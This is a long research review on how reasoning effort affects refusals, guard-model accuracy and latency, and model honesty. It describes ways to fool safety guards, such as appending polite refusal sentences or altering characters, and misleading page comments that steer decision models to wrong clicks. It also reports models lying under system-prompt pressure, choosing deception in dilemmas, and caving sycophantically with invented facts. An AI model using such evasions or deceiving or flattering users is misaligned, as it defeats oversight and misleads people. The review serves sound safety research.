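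In a small medical experiment, signs of concern inside a model often appeared before signs of refusal. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, used a second model to translate the internal state of Gemma-3-27B into plain language at each token. Gemma did not reason before responding. They gave it 20 harmless medical requests and 20 unsafe ones, of which it refused 14 and answered six. While Gemma was reading, signs of concern appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and also for the unsafe ones it later answered, but for none of the harmless ones. Signs of refusal appeared during reading for only five of the 14. Once Gemma began to respond, they appeared for all 14 and for none of the six.

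With so few requests, the exact shares are unreliable, and a translation may partly reflect what the translating model knows. But the order of events suggests that a model can detect harm as it reads a request and settle on a response only as it starts to write.

### Giving people more time, and models more effort

Refusing a request usually means applying a rule, and a rule's wording doesn't always match its purpose. Suppose a household bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the rule but leaves the floor clean, while a guest with filthy bare feet follows the rule and dirties the floor.

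*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) compared how people and models judge such cases. Some of the human participants had to answer within 4 seconds, and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Breaking the letter of a rule raised the share of people who saw a violation by 48 percentage points in the hurried group and 66 in the delayed group. Breaking its purpose raised that share by 39 points in the hurried group and 24 in the delayed group, so people with more time were more literal. The simple diffusion model doesn't fit this result either, because moving the thresholds further apart would have strengthened the influence of both letter and purpose. Nunes and colleagues favour the explanation that a delay lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction.

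They then ran five models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change in how they applied the rule. In Claude Sonnet 5, the influence of the letter fell from 79 points at low effort to 69 at high effort, the opposite of what happened in people. GPT-OSS-120B reported more violations at low effort than at medium or high. The test used short, innocent stories, so it didn't cover attempts at manipulation, and it didn't include models with no reasoning at all.

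Telling a model that time is short is different from limiting its computation. Nunes and colleagues told some models that they had 4 seconds to answer and told others to reflect for 15 seconds, but allowed both the same single token of output. The judgments of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did not change, but those of six other models did, some of them in ways unlike the human pattern. An experiment that creates time pressure only through wording measures how a model responds to being told to hurry, not how it performs with less computation.

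Written reasoning can still accumulate evidence. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. When the models answered immediately, they did about as well as guessing and relied mainly on the last few letters. When they reasoned first, they did better and gave almost equal weight to letters from every part of the sequence. In the traces Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back through the letters and wrote out running totals.

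So a reasoning model can build up a total when a task requires one. Even then, the amount of reasoning depended much more on the number of letters than on how close the counts were, unlike in a diffusion process, where the closest contests take longest.

### How far the drift-diffusion model fits

In the theory's terms, most of the refusals that Ri and colleagues studied look like a strong starting point followed by little drift. The outcome is largely predictable before the reasoning begins, and the reasoning rarely reverses it.

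"Starting point" is a loose term here, because a model has already read the whole request before it produces its first reasoning token. Much of what looks like bias may be a judgment the model reached while reading. This distinction matters less to a company cutting latency, because shortening the reasoning affects only what happens after the reading. On these models and prompts, shorter reasoning would weaken judgment less than the square-root law predicts, and would mainly raise or lower the refusal rate.

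The direction of that movement counts against the theory, which predicts that two models with opposite leans will differ most when they answer fast. Ri and colleagues found the reverse in the two most extreme of their models. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, the readiest to comply, complied even more, and GPT-OSS-20B, the readiest to refuse, refused even more. The variant of the theory in which an early lead reinforces itself fits this better, because extra time strengthens the lean. Neither version readily explains the last-moment collapse of the refusal signal, since both treat a decision as final once the total reaches a threshold.

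The standard model does best with GPT-OSS-20B on prompts that could go either way. That exception may matter for commercial products, because GPT-OSS-20B's safety training resembles that of OpenAI's own reasoning models, and o1-preview resisted human attackers better at higher effort. The resampling and truncation experiments used only open models with at most about 20 billion weights. Outsiders cannot repeat those measurements on frontier models whose internal state and full reasoning are private.

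The prompts also leave out requests that a model must decode before it can understand them, for which reasoning should matter most. Most of the jailbreaks that Ri and colleagues used were in plain language, so a model could take in everything relevant as it read. When o1 received its question in cipher, it had decoded nothing by the first token of its reasoning, so its internal state at that point could hardly have contained a decision about the hidden request. A model could settle nearly all ordinary refusals as it reads and still depend on its reasoning for encoded requests.

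## How much do fast detectors and decision models miss?

A company that cuts its main model's reasoning can add a separate detector that only checks requests, answers or web pages for harm. Some detectors add a few milliseconds and others take ten seconds.

### Kinds of detector

The fastest detectors are probes, small classifiers that take the main model's internal state as input. A probe adds very little computation because the main model has already done nearly all of it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a probe adds about 4 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 90 for separate guard models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

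A probe can only use information that the main model already represents. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) concludes that such monitors detect harm no better than the model's own behaviour does at the same false-alarm rate. A probe may be more useful when running the model faster has impaired its refusals but not its recognition of harm, as happened when Azizi and colleagues ran the looped model with fewer loops.

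A guard model is a separate language model that reads the text and labels it. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard write little more than the label itself. If a company checks both the request and the answer, and each step waits for the one before, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives the total wait as

$$L = T_{\text{request check}} + T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{answer check}} + 2T_{\text{network}}$$

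The network term appears twice because each check may run on an outside service. The paper cites guard latencies from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn. It also describes an attempt to shrink a guard from 7 billion weights to 67 million, which made the latency acceptable but reduced safety somewhat.

Some guards check an answer while the main model is still writing it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested one called ResponseGuard, which handles text and images and runs again after every sentence. Each check takes about 68 milliseconds. At 50 tokens a second, the main model takes 400 milliseconds to write a 20-token sentence, so the guard can finish checking one sentence well before the next is written.

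ResponseGuard cut off 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way through, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. False alarms accumulate when an answer is checked repeatedly. If the checks erred independently, a false-alarm rate of 3.3% per sentence would interrupt 28.5% of harmless ten-sentence answers.

The slowest guards reason before they give a label. GuardReasoner writes about 270 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons first, and it applies a policy the developer supplies, so the developer can change the rules without retraining the model.

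### Accuracy and speed on shared tests

Speeds from different papers are hard to compare because researchers use different hardware and process different numbers of inputs at once, as *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) warns. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many guards on the same nine public test sets.

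They scored accuracy with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flags that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of harmful items that the guard flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives F1 as a percentage for a selection of the guards, along with the time to reach a label.

| Guard | How it decides | F1, requests | F1, answers | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | Labels directly | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 |
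| WildGuard | Labels directly | 77.8 | 77.9 | 74 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, strict | Labels directly | 76.6 | 81.1 | 54 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, loose | Labels directly | 83.7 | 78.8 | 54 |
| ThinkGuard-8B | Labels, then explains | 78.8 | 79.5 | 38 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | Reasons, then labels | 77.6 | 79.0 | 425 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Reasons, then labels | 81.0 | 81.0 | 792 |
| REALGUARD-8B | Reasons without words | 82.8 | 81.6 | 57 |

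GuardReasoner-8B is much more accurate than Llama Guard 3, which has the same number of weights and takes a twenty-seventh of the time. But Qwen3Guard-4B weakens the case for reasoning, because it does about as well as GuardReasoner-8B with half the weights and no reasoning.

The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model. It can label text "controversial", which the strict setting counts as harmful and the loose setting as safe. Switching between them moves its score on requests by seven points, enough to put it below or above GuardReasoner-8B. So how borderline cases are counted matters more here than whether the guard reasons.

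Liu and colleagues built REALGUARD from GuardReasoner's weights, replacing its written reasoning in stages with steps that feed the model's internal state back into itself. The 8B version averages 1.6 of these steps, compared with GuardReasoner's 269 reasoning tokens, and is slightly more accurate. If an operator wants to know why it blocked something, a second small model writes an explanation, which takes another 245 milliseconds.

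Other groups report similar savings. CoLaGuard, described in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), also reasons without words and performs about as well as GuardReasoner-8B. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents ARBITER, which writes a case for "safe" and a case for "unsafe" before it decides. This takes 0.664 seconds per request, ten times as long as a version that doesn't reason. The comparison of guards that includes the warning about timings also describes LR-GUARD, a successor to ARBITER that reasons without words. LR-GUARD decides 133 times as fast as ARBITER when handling one request at a time, and 23 times as fast when handling 50 together.

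A classifier that isn't a chatbot-style model can also serve as a guard. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one that averages an F1 of 87.7 on requests, compared with 89.4 for the best guard in the paper's tests. The classifier's latency is up to 16.6 times lower than that of guards built from language models.

### What reasoning adds to a guard

The models in these comparisons differ in size and training as well as in reasoning. To isolate the effect of reasoning, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained two versions of the same small Llama model on GuardReasoner's 127,000 examples. One learned to write the reasoning and then the label, and the other only the label. Their average F1 scores were 81.35 and 81.42, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

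Na also had a reasoning guard write its reasoning again for the same inputs, and the guard's majority verdict changed on only about 5% of them. Ri and colleagues found something similar for refusals, where the outcome was mostly determined before the model wrote anything. Na suggests that guards may not need to reason, or that the public tests may be too easy for reasoning to help.

F1 and accuracy can also hide a false-alarm rate that is too high for practical use. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model as a safety classifier. With reasoning and its ordinary threshold, it caught 76.9% of harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones, which is more legitimate use than most companies would be willing to block.

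The researchers then raised the threshold until only 1% of harmless items were flagged. Recall fell to 13.8% with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it, even though reasoning generally improved overall accuracy in their experiments.

The cause seems to be overconfidence. After reasoning, the model gives nearly everything a probability of harm close to 0 or 1. Harmless items it misjudges then score as high as harmful ones, so no threshold can separate them. In one case, a Llama model first gave a harmless input a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning.

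In signal detection terms, the reasoning classifier's $d'$ is about 1.8 at the ordinary threshold. If its scores followed bell curves, a stricter threshold with 1% false alarms would catch about 29% of harmful items, twice what it actually caught. A single $d'$ or F1 score can therefore be a poor guide to how a reasoning guard will perform at a different threshold.

Na found the same problem in a guard for text and images. At a 1% false alarm rate, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Averaging the verdicts from several rounds of reasoning might produce more moderate scores, but it would take several times as much compute and help little if the verdict rarely changes between rounds. Chegini and colleagues had more success combining the scores from a reasoning run and a direct one.

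### One harmful request in a thousand

A 1% false-alarm rate may sound needlessly strict, but it is often too loose. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $H$ the share of those that the detector catches and $FA$ its false-alarm rate, the chance that a flag is correct is

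$$P = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)FA} = \frac{95}{95+999} \approx 8.7\%$$

On the traffic in this example, only about one flag in 11 is correct, and the detector's F1 is 16%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct, and its F1 would be 97%.

Chegini and colleagues' classifier would do worse. Without reasoning, at a 1% false alarm rate, it would catch 40 of the 100 harmful requests, and one flag in 26 would be correct. With reasoning, at its ordinary threshold, it would catch 77 but raise more than 15,000 false alarms, so one flag in 200 would be correct.

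Detectors may do better on real traffic than these figures suggest, because benchmarks contain many borderline cases. In the latency comparison that timed probes at 4 milliseconds, the guard ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts with 1% false alarms when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless prompts looked suspicious. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% in every combination of harmful and harmless prompts, so the detector in the example is realistic for some guards on some tests.

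A second review can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a slower model examines only the 1,094 flagged requests, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless ones. About 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones remain blocked, so nearly half of the blocks are correct. At 30 seconds per request, this review takes about nine hours of model time. Reviewing every request, flagged or not, would take 833 hours.

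Whether the second look is worth having depends on $R$, which here is not recall but, as in the threshold rule for decision models, the number of wrongful refusals that are as bad as one wrongful compliance. The costs per 100,000 requests, counted in wrongful refusals, are:

| Policy | Cost | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | $100R$ | $R$ is below about 1.1 |
| Block after the second look | $100 + 9.75R$ | $R$ is between about 1.1 and 190 |
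| Block every flag at once | $999 + 5R$ | $R$ is above about 190 |

For very serious harms, blocking every flagged request is better than taking a second look, because the second look lets through about five requests that the first detector had caught. For milder harms, the second look makes detection worthwhile at some values of $R$ below 10.5, where blocking every flagged request is worse than answering everything.

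The calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes on the flagged requests. If the same features of harmless requests trigger both detectors, the slower model will confirm many of the false alarms. It also never receives the five harmful requests that the first detector missed.

### Shortcuts in guard models

Guards can share mistakes because they learn from the same flawed data. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix, a common training set for guards. It contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on it can learn to treat an answer containing a refusal as safe and miss harmful content in the rest of the answer.

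The researchers tested this by adding a short, polite refusal to harmful answers. They tried three such sentences and counted how often at least one of them changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "unharmful". For comparison, they also tried adding three sentences that weren't refusals.

| Guard | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by another sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
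| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all the harmful answers in the test. WildGuard caught only 67.4% of them without a refusal sentence, so adding one made it miss more than half of the harmful answers it would otherwise have caught.

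Reasoning did not prevent GuardReasoner's verdicts from flipping. Across the three sentences, the 8B version changed its verdict on an average of 9.9% of harmful answers, compared with 3.1% for the 8B Qwen3Guard, which labels text directly. Training data seem to matter more than reasoning. Both Nemotron guards were trained on a dataset that includes many kinds of safe answer, and the sentences barely affected them, although only one was trained on written reasoning.

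In each of the three families where Feng and colleagues could compare sizes, the smaller guard was also more easily fooled, by an average of six to seven percentage points. A company that uses a smaller guard to save time may therefore find that it is fooled more often under attack than its benchmark score suggests. Feng and colleagues also cut the average flip rate in seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% by suppressing a few internal components, without retraining the guards or slowing them down.

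*Safety Beyond the Interface* cites cruder attacks that alter individual characters in a text and get past some commercial filters up to 100% of the time.

### Decision models on misleading pages

Decision models, which return a choice or a probability without writing anything, are newer than guard models, and outside researchers have only begun to test attacks on them. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's Decisions API, Microsoft-Decision-1 and two versions of Jev on simulated browser tasks to see whether a misleading comment on a web page could make them click the wrong button.

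They wrote 1,440 tasks, such as comparing two numbers, adding up amounts or working out a percentage. The tasks cover six kinds of calculation at eight levels of difficulty. Each page shows some records, a comment from an outside person and two to four buttons. The records always contain enough information to find the right answer.

Every task has three versions, which differ only in the comment. In the first, the comment is harmless. In the second, it gives a wrong answer. In the third, it misstates what the records mean, so that a correct calculation leads to the wrong button. An attack counts as successful only if the model clicks the specific wrong button the attacker wanted.

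| Model | Right on clean pages | Fooled by wrong answer | Fooled by wrong meaning | Fooled by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8% | 62.5% | 60.7% | 86.4% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5% | 18.9% | 70.6% | 78.8% |
| OpenAI's Decisions API | 79.0% | 63.0% | 42.7% | 75.5% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 93.6% | 56.7% | 56.0% | 84.2% |
| Average | 91.0% | 50.3% | 57.5% | 81.2% |

The average model got 91.0% of clean pages right, but at least one of the two misleading comments succeeded on 81.2% of tasks. Comments that gave a false answer misled Jev 1.14 much less often than Jev 1.13, but comments that gave a false account of the records misled it more often. A developer who tested only the false-answer comments would have concluded that the update had largely fixed the problem.

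Attacks that used false answers worked best on hard tasks, where the model probably couldn't check the sum in a single step. False meanings worked best on easy tasks because the model could reliably do the calculation the attacker had set up, so being better at arithmetic made the models easier to fool this way.

### Confidence under attack

Li and colleagues also measured whether the models' probabilities stayed accurate on misleading pages. They sorted decisions into 15 bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

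$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of decisions in band $b$ and $N$ is the total. The average error across the four models was 2.6% on clean pages, 36.7% on pages with a false answer and 36.1% on pages with a false meaning.

The effect on a filter is easiest to see in Jev 1.13. Suppose that an operator lets the model act alone only when its confidence reaches some threshold. These are the results for 1,440 clean pages and the same 1,440 pages with a false answer:

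| Threshold | Clean pages acted on | Of those, wrong | Misleading pages acted on | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,251 | 9 (0.7%) | 924 | 696 (75%) |
| 95% | 1,091 | 2 (0.2%) | 484 | 464 (96%) |

Raising the threshold prevents 232 wrong clicks on the misleading pages, but it also sends another 160 clean pages for review. Jev still acts on a third of the misleading pages without help, and nearly all of those actions are wrong. An operator who had calibrated Jev on ordinary pages would expect about one error in 500 decisions at this threshold.

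An attacker who can write on the page can therefore make the probabilities inaccurate in the cases an operator's blocking threshold is meant to catch. Testing on past data won't reveal this unless the data include attacks.

### Thirty tokens of reasoning

Li and colleagues then tested what a little reasoning would change. OpenAI's Decisions API and its ordinary GPT-6 Luna chat model share a base model, so they gave both the same 48 tasks, one for each combination of calculation and difficulty. Each task had one clean page and two misleading ones. The researchers instructed both models to weigh outside comments cautiously against the original records.

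| Version of Luna | Reasoning tokens | Right on clean pages | Right on misleading pages | Mean latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions API | n/a | 77.08% | 38.54% | 0.29 s |
| Chat, no reasoning | 0 | 87.50% | 68.75% | 1.19 s |
| Chat, low effort | 28 | 100% | 95.83% | 1.94 s |
| Chat, medium effort | 36 | 100% | 97.92% | 1.96 s |
| Chat, high effort | 39 | 100% | 98.96% | 1.87 s |

Luna, a chat model, reached 95.83% accuracy on misleading pages using fewer than 30 reasoning tokens on average, compared with 38.54% for the Decisions API. Luna reached 68.75% without any reasoning, so 30 points of the 57-point gap come from switching to the chat model and 27 from letting it reason. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning, but reasoning explains only about half of it. The two products may differ in training and in how they handle a prompt, and the experiment doesn't show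 which difference accounts for the other 30 points.

The 27-point gain is still large for 0.75 seconds. It represents 26 of 96 misleading pages, far more than chance would produce. With the basic instructions, which didn't include anything about caution, low-effort reasoning raised the chat model's accuracy by a similar amount, from 54% to 83%.

This result goes against the drift-diffusion model's prediction that extra time makes errors more likely when the evidence is misleading. The text contained the information needed to check the comment, and a few tokens of reasoning let the AI model do the sum and compare the result with the comment. Reasoning helped because it produced better evidence, which it couldn't do if nothing in the text showed that the comment was false.

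Arithmetic is also the kind of task where written reasoning helps most, and judging whether an email is a trap may not break down into steps as easily. Luna's accuracy rose on clean pages too, from 87.5% to 100%, so some of the gain on misleading pages probably came from better calculation rather than better recognition of misleading content.

Telling the models to be cautious was a poor substitute for reasoning. On the full set of tasks, it made false answers less successful against all four decision models but false meanings more successful against three of them. Telling them to ignore outside information worked much better, cutting successful attacks on Jev 1.13 from 61.6% to 10.1% with no loss on clean pages. It worked less well on OpenAI's Decisions API, where 41.7% of attacks still succeeded. An agent also can't ignore comments if the user has asked it to summarise them.

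That instruction's success suggests that some of the original failures came from misplaced trust. On a real page, a note explaining what the records mean may well be correct, and the basic instructions didn't tell the models to distrust it. On the other hand, Li and colleagues fixed each comment in advance, and an attacker who could try several wordings on the same model would presumably succeed more often.

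Checking the agent's 200 actions adds about six and a half minutes at 1.94 seconds per check and about one minute at 0.29 seconds, compared with 100 minutes at 30 seconds. But the tasks were synthetic, each involved a single click, and none contained a harmful request. The results show how easily these models accept a false statement about numbers, and are weak evidence of how often the models would approve a dangerous command or miss a request for help with a crime.

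Red Hat's *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev more directly with the products it might replace, setting it against Red Hat's own guardrails on safety, cost and latency. Red Hat has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells a platform on which customers run guardrails. Three weeks earlier, Geada, who co-wrote the benchmark, had published instructions for running guardrails on that platform in *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Geada, 2026).

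Any such comparison also depends on the threshold testers choose for Jev, because it returns a probability while most guard models return a label. Saha (2026), writing with Hamel Husain in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warns that many people keep the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. A fair test would set every detector to the same false-alarm rate, preferably 1% or lower, and count the harmful requests each one missed.

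## Does answering quickly make a model less honest?

A model can mislead someone by lying, by stating an error with too much confidence, or by agreeing with the person against the evidence (sycophancy). Suppose an investor asks whether a company made a profit last year. If the model has accounts showing a loss but reports a profit because its system prompt tells it to protect the company's image, it is lying. If it has no accounts and states a figure anyway, it is overconfident. If it correctly reports a loss and then changes its answer because the investor is sure there was a profit, it is being sycophantic.

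Lying is the hardest of these to measure, because a tester has to know what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) gives the model a reason to lie, then asks about the same fact three times without pressure. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie only if it contradicts what the model says without pressure.

### People in a hurry

The idea that answering quickly makes dishonesty more likely comes from experiments on people. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, argued that people automatically pursue gain and need time to restrain themselves. In their experiment, students rolled a die under a cup and looked through a small hole in the top, so nobody else could see the result. The researchers later picked some of the students and paid them 10 shekels (about $2.50) for each point they had reported. Nobody could tell whether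 a particular student had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5.

In the first experiment, 72 students rolled a die three times and reported the first roll. Those with a 20-second limit reported 4.56 on average, and those with no limit reported 3.87. The second experiment, also with 72 students, allowed only one roll, because people who see a higher number on a later roll find it easier to justify reporting that one. The average was 4.38 with an eight-second limit. Without a limit it was 3.42, which shows no sign of lying. Forgetfulness doesn't explain the gap, since 13 other students who had to report a single roll within eight seconds all remembered it correctly.

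The result did not replicate. *Does Honesty Require Time?* (Van der Cruyssen et al., 2020) reports two preregistered replications of the second experiment, the first with 428 people and the second with 297. The correlations between time pressure and cheating were 0.05 and 0.03. If cheating was measured as the number reported, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about 0.17 points between the groups, compared with 0.96 in the original. In the first replication, the data were 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one. In the second, they were almost 10 times as likely.

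Köbis and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, combined 73 results from 12,711 people. Time pressure was only one of the methods these experiments used to make people rely on intuition. When a lie harmed nobody in particular, relying on intuition multiplied the odds of lying by about 1.46, which would raise a 25% rate of lying to 33%. When a lie harmed a specific person, relying on intuition had no significant effect.

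Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, tested that distinction on 764 people in China. The cheating rate was 27% among people with a 13-second limit and 25% among those without one. People cheated more when they believed another participant would lose money as a result (30% compared with 22%), which is hard to reconcile with the theory. Cheng and colleagues point out that many of the experiments Köbis and colleagues combined used methods with a poor replication record, such as mentally exhausting people first.

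But their own test was not very strong. People with no time limit took only 14 seconds on average, against 10 for the hurried group. Where the lie harmed nobody in particular, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on the odds of cheating ran from a 28% fall to a 90% rise, which includes the 46% rise from the meta-analysis. So haste may still have a small effect on lies with no obvious victim, but the large effect that Shalvi and colleagues reported is probably not real.

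### Reasoning before choosing honesty or deception

The closest equivalent for language models is an experiment in *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind. The researchers gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and telling the truth would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model chose between an honest and a deceptive option, and the researchers measured the probability it assigned to each.

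The model either had to choose immediately or first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no length limit. The main tests used open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, in versions without special training to reason, so they isolate the effect of reasoning at the time of answering.

When the models chose immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made them more honest in every model family, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial reasoning model, also became more honest when it reasoned, but it was about equally honest at low, medium and high effort. A company could apparently reduce that model's reasoning effort without making it much less honest, as long as it kept reasoning on.

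The models' written arguments don't fully explain the gain. Yuan and colleagues took Gemma's reasoning, cut it off just before it revealed the decision, and asked Gemini to predict the choice. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when Gemma went on to choose honesty, but only 53% of the time, about chance, when Gemma chose deception. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

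Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. A model that keeps writing moves through many internal states, and they think it is more likely to drift out of deception than out of honesty. When they sampled a new answer to the same dilemma, for instance, deceptive answers flipped to honest ones far more often than the reverse.

That finding proves little, because it would appear in any model that is usually honest. Two random answers to the same prompt are as likely to be honest then deceptive as deceptive then honest, so the *number* of flips in each direction should be equal. If 80% of answers are honest, the flip *rate* among deceptive answers must then be four times as high as the rate among honest answers.

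Another of their tests avoids this problem by using equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases. The researchers took pairs of reasoning traces that led to the same choice and blended the internal states at the end of each. In Gemma-3-12B, all 192 blends of two honest traces stayed honest throughout, while 31 of 192 blends of two deceptive traces lost the deceptive answer at some point. A small Qwen model showed no difference until the researchers added noise.

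All of this concerns what a model recommends to somebody else. A model could advise a user to confess and still lie itself. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows system prompt instructions to assert something it knows is false when it judges the harm to be low. That is lying in the strict sense, but the comparison is between models rather than effort levels.

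No published experiment appears to have measured strict lying in one model at several effort levels, or how often a hurried agent claims to have done work that it skipped. An experiment on lying would have to establish the model's beliefs separately at each level. Otherwise, a model that works out the truth only at high effort would seem to be lying when it gets the answer wrong at low effort.

### Agreeing with the user

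The evidence on sycophancy is better. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models about 3,000 questions with known answers, first neutrally and then with a suggested wrong answer. The suggestion came either from the user ("I think the answer might be…") or from "a Stanford professor". The models answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often they switched from a correct answer to the suggested wrong one.

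| Model | User, direct | User, reasoning | Professor, direct | Professor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, some of them enormously, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in to users about twice as often when it reasoned. o3-mini reasons privately before any answer, so its "direct" answers were not really immediate. All six models are now old, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result is reason enough not to assume that a newer model would behave like the majority.

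Both with and without reasoning, the models were more sycophantic on questions of opinion or moral judgment, where there is no right answer to defend. They also gave in more often on factual questions they had first answered incorrectly, presumably because they were less sure of those answers.

When a model reasons and still gives in to the user's suggested answer, the reasoning can make matters worse. Feng, Chen and colleagues found cases in which calculation errors, invented facts and contradictions led to the suggested answer. A user who sees a page of working that ends in her own guess may well take it for independent confirmation.

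Asking a model to reason seems to provide some of the benefit before the reasoning starts. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the instruction to reason step by step strengthened the model's internal preference for its own answer before it had written a word. Yuan and colleagues saw something similar in their dilemmas. An experimenter who asks a model to reason therefore changes both the prompt and the amount of computation. A product that kept the instruction but shortened the reasoning might keep part of the gain.

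Within a single setting, longer reasoning isn't reliably associated with less sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found only weak correlations between reasoning length and sycophancy in models that take both images and text, positive in some models and negative in others. These correlations are a poor test of how effort affects sycophancy, because hard questions may produce both longer reasoning and more sycophancy.

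### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Most of the evidence on factual errors points against longer reasoning. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without web access. They varied how long each model reasoned, and told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure of the answer.

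On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions answered wrongly rose with effort by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. The share answered correctly did not rise consistently in most models. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort.

Two models made fewer errors when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they declined to answer more often. For Grok-3 mini, 93% of the errors that disappeared on SimpleQA became "I don't know" rather than correct answers. Whether errors rose or fell, longer reasoning changed the models' willingness to answer much more than it changed their knowledge. Similarly, many safety interventions move the refusal threshold without improving the judgment behind it.

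Zhao and colleagues give an example of how this happens. When asked about an award, gpt-oss-20b gave up at low effort. At high effort, it suggested the year was "maybe" 2005, made up supporting details, became "fairly sure" and wrongly answered 2005. This looks like the self-reinforcing variant of the drift-diffusion model, in which an early lead for one option makes that lead grow faster.

They also report that wrong answers first appear 17% of the way through the reasoning at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort, and take this as a further sign of early commitment. But measured in tokens, wrong answers appear later at high effort. The reasoning is more than eight times as long, so 17% of it is about three times as many tokens as 46% of the low-effort reasoning.

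There is a mathematical reason to expect little from extra reasoning about isolated facts, such as the birthday of an obscure person. Let $A$ be the true answer, $M$ the trained model and $Y$ its response to a given question. If nothing in the question gives the answer away, the response can depend on the truth only through what the model learned in training, and so

$$I(A;Y) \le I(A;M)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. More reasoning changes $Y$, but it can't raise the limit on the right.

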